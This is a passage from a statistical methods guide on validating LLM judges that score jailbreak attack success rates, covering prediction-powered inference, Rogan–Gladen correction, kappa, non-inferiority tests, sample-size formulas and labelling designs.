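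0.30 × 0.70/900 + (0.11 − 0.05²)/100 = 0.0013

The 0.11 is the share of labelled cases on which the judge and the human disagree. The standard error is 3.6 points, and the margin of error is 7.1 points. If the team had used only its 100 human labels, the margin of error would have been 8.5 points.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

ASR = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

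Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the variance-minimising λ, which is 0.62 here. All four methods below estimate an ASR of 25%, because the judge flagged 30% of both the labelled and the unlabelled responses.

| Method, on the same 100 labels | Margin of error in points |
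|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.8 |
| Human labels alone | 8.5 |
| PPI | 7.1 |
| PPI++ | 6.1 |

In this example, the Rogan–Gladen correction does slightly worse than using the human labels alone and ignoring the judge's 900 other verdicts. Lee and colleagues calculated that, with unlimited judged responses and both error rates at 10%, their method beats human labels alone only if the true ASR is between about 17% and 83%. If both error rates are above about 15%, it never does. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

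Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena data with 10% of the cases labelled, fewer than 50 per comparison. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and the gap would be much smaller for a good jailbreak judge.

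The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than PPI because it ignores how many of the labelled cases are harmful. That count is misleading unless the labelled cases are a random subset of the new responses. Using the team's original 100 labelled cases, PPI would subtract 2 points from 30% and give 28%, because the 4 misses in that sample nearly cancelled the 6 false alarms. At a base rate of 25%, there would be fewer misses and more false alarms, so the judge would overstate the ASR by 5 points. Lee and colleagues chose Rogan–Gladen to avoid this error, since researchers often label a calibration set in advance and reuse it.

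A team that can label a random subset of the responses it is reporting on should therefore use PPI++. If the labeled sample has a different share of harmful cases from the reported responses, Rogan–Gladen is the better choice, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, offer a third option for very small samples. Their method restricts each error rate to a plausible range estimated from the labels, then finds the ASR and error rates that best fit all the data. This introduces some bias but reduces variance. The basic version reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%, about as much as 10% more labels would.

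### Tests on uncorrected judge scores

Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with humans, then run significance tests on its scores as though people had assigned them. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no real difference between conditions, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference 5% of the time. With yes-or-no labels and a kappa of 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale, the test found one about 37% of the time. On rating scales, the problem was worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

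High agreement doesn't protect against this, probably because a test can more easily detect a judge's small systematic errors when the judge has little random error. The 37% depends on the biases Arawjo simulated. If a judge's error rates are identical for two attacks with the same true ASR, the observed rates will match on average, and an ordinary test is safe. But a single agreement figure can't show that the error rates are identical.

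Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 student essays on four topics. Six language models graded the essays, and their averaged scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 against human grades on 30 essays per topic. A test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The PPI-corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the 30 essays per topic 300 times, the corrected test wrongly found a difference in 5% of the draws.

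Correction is worth the effort only if the judge is good enough. Arawjo measures this by ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. With N responses in all, of which people label n, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from this many human labels:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

In the PPI example ρ² is 0.53, so the team's 100 labels give about as much precision as 193 would without the judge. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1.5, and discarding the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. For yes-or-no labels, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Arawjo also advises at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition, none of them used to tune the judge.

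Like kappa, ρ² falls as the base rate falls. For a judge whose false positive and false negative rates are both 10%, ρ² is 0.63 when 40% of responses are harmful, 0.39 at 10% and 0.12 at 2%. Such a judge could therefore be well worth using on a model that is easy to jailbreak but of little use on one that attacks rarely jailbreak.

If the judge and the humans agree on every labelled case, PPI makes no correction and adds no uncertainty for judge error, much as the Wald interval shrinks to zero width after a perfect score. Evalstats doesn't yet guard against this. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary cases to each condition's labelled set, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing them.

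## How many cases an evaluator comparison needs

To plan a validation sample, a team can decide how precise the answer has to be, guess the rates it will find, and solve the interval formulas for the number of cases. The numbers below use a 95% confidence level and assume independent cases. For tests, they also assume 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

### One rate to a chosen margin

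Setting the Wald margin of error equal to a chosen margin m and solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

*Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli, 2024) recommends this formula to radiologists, who check a test against a reference diagnosis much as a jailbreak team checks a judge against human labels. A team that expects 90% agreement needs 139 cases for a margin of error of 5 percentage points and 385 for a margin of 3.

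| Expected agreement | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Wilson lower limit 5 points below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 289 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 196 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 139 |

The last column is for teams that care about how low the judge's agreement rate could be. The Wilson interval extends further below a high rate than above it, so 73 cases with 95% agreement give a lower limit of about 87%. Raising that limit to 90% takes 139 cases. The formula is the same, except that p is the lower limit, here 90%.

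Some studies instead check a fixed share of responses, as Pal did with 10% of replies, or about 80 per model. At that rate, people would label 20 responses in a study of 200 and 1,000 in a study of 10,000. If the judge agreed with people on 90% of each sample, the Wilson intervals would be 70% to 97% for 20 cases, 81% to 95% for 80 and 88% to 92% for 1,000. The smallest sample would tell researchers very little. The largest would cost $1,840 at the price per label in Souly and colleagues' study, although $708 would be enough for a margin of 3 points. Precision depends almost entirely on the number of labels. For a given number, covering a tenth of all the responses narrows the margin by only about 5%.

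### Error rates and rare errors

For a false negative rate, n is the number of harmful cases, so the team divides n by the base rate to get the total number of responses to label. If it expects a false negative rate of 10% and wants a margin of 5 points, it needs 139 harmful cases. That means labelling about 695 responses at a base rate of 20%, or about 2,780 at a base rate of 5%. Monti and colleagues get 692 for the 20% base rate because they round only at the end.

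These totals are enough only on average. About half of all random samples of 695 would contain fewer than 139 harmful responses. A team that wants a 90% chance of getting at least 139 would need a sample of about 765.

By the rule of three, it takes about 60 cases without an error to show that an error rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. But a good judge can easily fail such a test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 harmful cases without a miss. A plan that allows one miss needs about 475 harmful cases to support the same 1% bound, and one that allows two needs about 630. The team should decide how many misses to allow before testing, since adding cases after each miss until the bound looks good would make the stated confidence too high.

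A team may also want to know whether a judge's error rate differs between two target models. The samples are then separate, and the number needed from each model is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 0.84 is the normal value for 80% power. To detect the difference between false positive rates of 16% and 30%, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, a team needs about 140 harmless responses from each system.

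### Two judges on the same cases

For McNemar's test, the number of cases depends on the difference δ between the judges' agreement rates and on ψ, the share of cases that are discordant:

n = [1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²)]² / δ²

Judges A and B differed by 6 percentage points and disagreed on 16% of cases. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power at the 5% significance level requires (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.395)² / 0.06², or about 347 cases. The comparison used 100 cases, which gave it only about a 32% chance of detecting the difference.

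| True difference | 10% discordant | 16% discordant | 25% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 870 | 1,393 | 2,178 |
| 6 points | 216 | 347 | 543 |
| 10 points | 77 | 124 | 194 |

The formula applies to the large-sample version of the test. The exact test needs more cases, roughly a tenth more for the invented judges.

Monti and colleagues work through a comparison of two methods with accuracies of 95% and 90%. Their calculator gives 438 cases if both methods assess every case and 435 per method if each has its own cases. The 438 matches the formula with 14% of cases discordant (one method right and the other wrong), the share expected if the methods' errors are unrelated. If the weaker method also made all of the better method's errors, only 5% of cases would be discordant and 155 would be enough. A calculator that takes only the two accuracies as input has to assume how much the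 errors overlap, and it will probably overestimate the number of cases needed for judges that tend to err on the same responses.

A team comparing judges can count the discordant cases before paying for any human labels, so it doesn't have to guess ψ. If it only needs to know which judge is better, it can label just those cases. For the invented judges, that means about 56 human labels instead of 347, at a cost of about $103 instead of $638.

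If missed harm matters most, the same formula can be applied to the harmful cases alone. If the two evaluators disagree on 16% of harmful cases, detecting a 6-point difference in their false negative rates requires 347 harmful cases. That means collecting about 1,735 responses if 20% of them are harmful.

### Kappa

Planning a study around kappa takes more cases than many teams expect. Donner and Eliasziw published the usual method in 1992, and Sim and Wright later turned it into tables. It treats the labels as having three possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on kappa and on the share π of harmful labels:

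- both raters say harmful: π² + π(1 − π)κ
- both say harmless: (1 − π)² + π(1 − π)κ
- they disagree: 2π(1 − π)(1 − κ)

The team chooses the lowest kappa it would accept, κ₀, and the kappa it expects, κ₁. If P₀ and P₁ are an outcome's probabilities under each, the number of cases is

n = 7.85 / Σ (P₁ − P₀)²/P₀

Showing that a judge with a kappa of 0.70 is better than 0.60 takes 503 cases when half of them are harmful, the figure that Monti and colleagues report. The probabilities that both raters say harmful, that both say safe and that they disagree change from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.425, 0.425 and 0.15. The squares of these changes, each divided by the original probability, sum to 0.0156. The same comparison takes 768 cases when 20% are harmful, 1,340 at 10% and about 2,500 at 5%.

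Monti and colleagues also calculate that measuring a kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05 takes 784 cases. This is a strict target because, when half the cases are harmful, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to 85% agreement and a margin of 0.05 in kappa to only 2.5 percentage points of agreement. *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, a medical study, used a margin of 0.2 around a kappa of 0.5 and needed only 78 patients for a three-category scale. It used kappaSize, a free R package.

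Adding raters reduces the number of cases needed. With two raters, distinguishing a kappa of 0.75 from 0.40 takes 54 cases if half are positive and 132 if a tenth are. *Grading reflective essays*, which used three raters, gives corresponding figures of 28 and 77.

### Showing that a judge is no worse than a person

A test that finds no significant difference between a judge and a human annotator doesn't show that they are equally good, because a small sample would usually give the same result. The team needs a non-inferiority test, in which it states the largest shortfall M it would accept and tries to rule out anything worse. If d is the judge's true accuracy minus the person's, the approximate number of cases is

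n = 6.18 × (ψ − d²) / (M + d)²

The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.84)², since the test is one-sided. If the judge and the person are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on 16% of cases, the team needs 396 cases for a margin of 5 points and 99 for 10 points. A 5-point margin requires 1,097 cases if the judge is really 2 points worse than the person, and 202 if it is 2 points better.

Both the judge and the person need something to be compared with. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the other annotators:

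- At least three people label the same cases.
- The test removes one person at a time and checks, on each case, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the others. Ties count for both.
- A one-sided test asks whether the judge does as well as the removed person, within a tolerance ε. A correction allows for testing several people.
- The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in this sense.

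Calderon and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because using a judge saves more money when it replaces more expensive people. They require at least 30 cases for the test's normal approximation. With a tolerance of 0.2, the best judge passed with fewer than 100 cases on most of their ten datasets, and with fewer than 50 on half of them. With a tolerance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 cases, and it never passed on three datasets.

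For a judge exactly as good as the annotators, the non-inferiority formula gives similar numbers, about 25 cases at a tolerance of 0.2 and 99 at 0.1, before the correction for several tests. Under this formula, halving the tolerance should quadruple the required sample, but Calderon and colleagues found that the sample typically only doubled. This may be because the best judges did better than the annotators they replaced, which would make the tolerance matter less.

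The required samples are small because the tolerance is generous. With ε at 0.2, a judge can pass even if its losses to the removed annotator exceed its wins by nearly 20 cases per hundred. On jailbreak data, a useless judge could therefore pass. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful and each annotator independently mislabels 10% of cases. A judge that calls everything harmless would lose to the removed annotator on about 15% of cases and win on about 7%. This 8-point shortfall is well within the tolerance, and with 100 cases the judge would pass more often than not.

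Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose weighting each case by the inverse of how common its majority label is. With two labels, this reduces the effective sample size to 4np(1 − p), where n is the number of cases and p is the base rate. If 5% of 200 cases are harmful, the effective sample size is only 38. A team checking a jailbreak judge should use the weighted version and plan for the smaller effective sample.

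The alternative annotator test also requires the same people to label all the cases. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its test repeatedly resamples the cases, draws at least three human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's label and compares the panel's agreement before and after. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, so a judge that always gives the most common label would lower the score.

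By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel's must be at least 0.78; if the human panel's is 0.50, the mixed panel's must be at least 0.45. This rule allows a smaller drop in alpha when people agree well, whereas Calderon and colleagues allow the most tolerance for experts.

Omar and colleagues report that about 100 cases are often enough, but their analysis of real data covers judges that passed with 300. The analysis therefore shows how quickly a good judge can pass, and a borderline judge may need far more cases. Of 201 judge-dataset pairings, 71 passed with the default prompting method and 95 passed with the best method for each judge.

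### When the goal is the attack success rate

A team that mainly wants an accurate ASR can plan for that directly. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge labels all N responses and people label a random sample of n. The human labels are used to correct the judge's result, as in prediction-powered inference.

The plan starts from n*, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge. It also needs R², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Solving Kim's variance equation for the number of human labels gives

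n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

This is Arawjo's formula for the effective number of labels, rearranged. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70, so the team needs 65 human labels if it has 2,000 judged responses and 93 if it has 400. However many responses the judge labels, n can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

Estimating an ASR of about 25% with a margin of error of 5 points takes 289 human labels without a judge. It takes 161 with 1,000 judged responses and the judge from the prediction-powered example, whose R² was 0.53. This reduction mostly disappears when attacks rarely work. At a base rate of 2%, a judge with 10% error rates has an R² of 0.12, so in Kim's example with 2,000 responses, the team would need 179 labels instead of 65.

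The team has to estimate R² from an earlier sample, and Kim warns that a pilot can overestimate it. If the team plans for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, its 65 labels give an effective sample size of about 126 instead of the intended 200. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low R² or trying a range of values.

### Counting requests as well as responses

If several cases come from the same request, the team should multiply n by the design effect. With three responses per request and a within-request correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so a 5-point margin requires 223 cases instead of 139, drawn from about 75 requests.

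Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier results can predict this loss of precision. One test used mathematics problems based on shared templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. Based on a pilot with 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52.

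The other test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Ten public submissions were enough to predict the typical loss for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Three submissions did almost as well. Individual submissions varied much more.

Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With six sources, predictions ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. The team can use the pilot results to calculate the precision of each feasible design before choosing one. At the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for templates, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

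Qiu's predictions were accurate only when they were corrected for the limited number of sources. If a team uses 50 of a benchmark's 100 requests, the correction halves the part of the variance that comes from differences between requests, and if the team uses all 100, it removes that part. The corrected result describes the judge's accuracy only on that benchmark, so a team that wants to generalise to other harmful requests should leave the correction out.

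These tests concerned models' scores, and the correlation between a judge's errors could be different. A team can estimate that correlation from any earlier human-labelled set that records which responses answer the same request.

### Choosing which responses to label

Suppose the invented judge, with its two 10% error rates, evaluates responses of which 10% are harmful. It flags 18% of them, and half of those flags are correct. It passes the other 82%, of which about 1.2% are harmful. If the team labels 200 responses chosen at random, the margin on the judge's agreement rate is 4.2 points. If the team instead labels 100 flagged and 100 passed responses and weights the results by 18% and 82%, the margin falls to 2.5 points. A random sample would need 556 labels to match that.

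The same design makes the false negative rate less precise. Its margin is about 16 points, compared with 13 for the random sample, because missed harm appears only among passed responses and the team has labelled fewer of those. The best split for this rate is about 180 passed and 20 flagged, but even that gives a margin of 12.5 points. All these margins are rough because there are so few misses.

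A second judge can help find harmful responses that the first judge missed. The first judge passes 820 of 1,000 responses, including 10 harmful ones. If a second judge has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, it flags about 90 of those 820. Labelling those 90 would find about nine of the 10 misses, compared with about one if the team labelled 90 of the 820 at random. Real judges share errors, so the team must also label some responses that both judges passed and weight each group by its size.

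A sample can also be divided by attack. Labeling the same number of responses per attack is best for comparing the judge's accuracy across attacks, but a margin of 5 points for each of the 13 attack types in Yin and colleagues' study would take about 1,800 labels. For the overall rate, choosing the best division often helps only a little. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of the responses and 0.3 for the rest. The best division requires 94 human labels, while simple random sampling requires 102 by the same equation. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%.

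### More cases or more annotators

Three hundred labels can cover 300 cases once or 100 cases three times. If each annotator independently mislabels 5% of cases and the judge's true accuracy is 90%, label errors make the judge look less accurate than it is. A majority vote among three annotators removes most of that bias. The team can get the same majority with fewer labels by asking a third person only when the first two disagree.

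| Use of 300 labels | Cases | Expected agreement | Standard error in points | Typical total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per case | 300 | 86.0% | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Three labels per case | 100 | 89.4% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Third label only when two disagree | 143 | 89.4% | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If annotators mislabel only 2% of cases, one label per case gives a lower total error than three (2.4 points compared with 3.0).

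Single labels are also the better choice for comparing two judges, because label noise affects both of them. With 5% of labels wrong, a true difference of 6 points appears as 5.4, and the team needs about 430 cases labelled once. With three labels per case, it needs about 360 cases, or 1,080 labels. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that, for a fixed budget, having people rate every document once gave more stable results than having them rate half as many twice.

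This advice assumes that annotators' mistakes are unrelated. If one strict person labels everything, adding more cases won't average out that strictness. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits across items increased both the total budget and the best number of raters per item, which rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. Even if each response gets only one label, a team should divide the work among several people.

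A reasonable compromise is to label every case once and a random subset twice. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and a second expert relabelled 100 of them. On one of the study's categories, kappa with the first expert was 0.52 for the judge and 0.54 for the second expert. The paper presents this as a sign that the distinction was hard. The second figure comes from only 100 responses, so it doesn't establish that the judge and the second expert are equally reliable. Without it, though, readers might have blamed the disagreement on the judge alone.

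### Pilot samples

All these plans require the team to guess rates it doesn't yet know. A small pilot doesn't narrow the guess much. If a judge agrees with people on 27 of 30 pilot cases, the Wilson interval is 74% to 97%, and the number of cases needed for a 5-point margin could be anywhere from about 50 to 290. Planning for a rate towards the pessimistic end is safer. Pilots are better at revealing unclear instructions and showing roughly how common harmful responses are.

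If a team uses the pilot to revise the judge's prompt, it should leave those cases out of the final check, since the judge will probably do better on them than on new ones. It should also label enough cases for the analysis it intends to run. For example, Arawjo's software does not correct an ASR with fewer than 15 human labels.

### What to report

Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe their annotators, report how well those annotators agree and justify the tolerance they chose. Pal wants raw counts and the judge's error rates for each model. Together with the calculations above, this suggests a short list:

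- how the team chose the cases, including the number of requests, the responses per request and any weights
- the four counts of judge label against human label, for each model and attack
- for two judges, the number of cases that only one of them got right, in each direction
- an interval for every rate, with the method used
- who labelled the cases, how many labels each case received and how often the labellers agreed
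- the margin or difference the sample was meant to detect, and whether the team fixed the sample size in advance
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and whether any labelled cases helped to tune it
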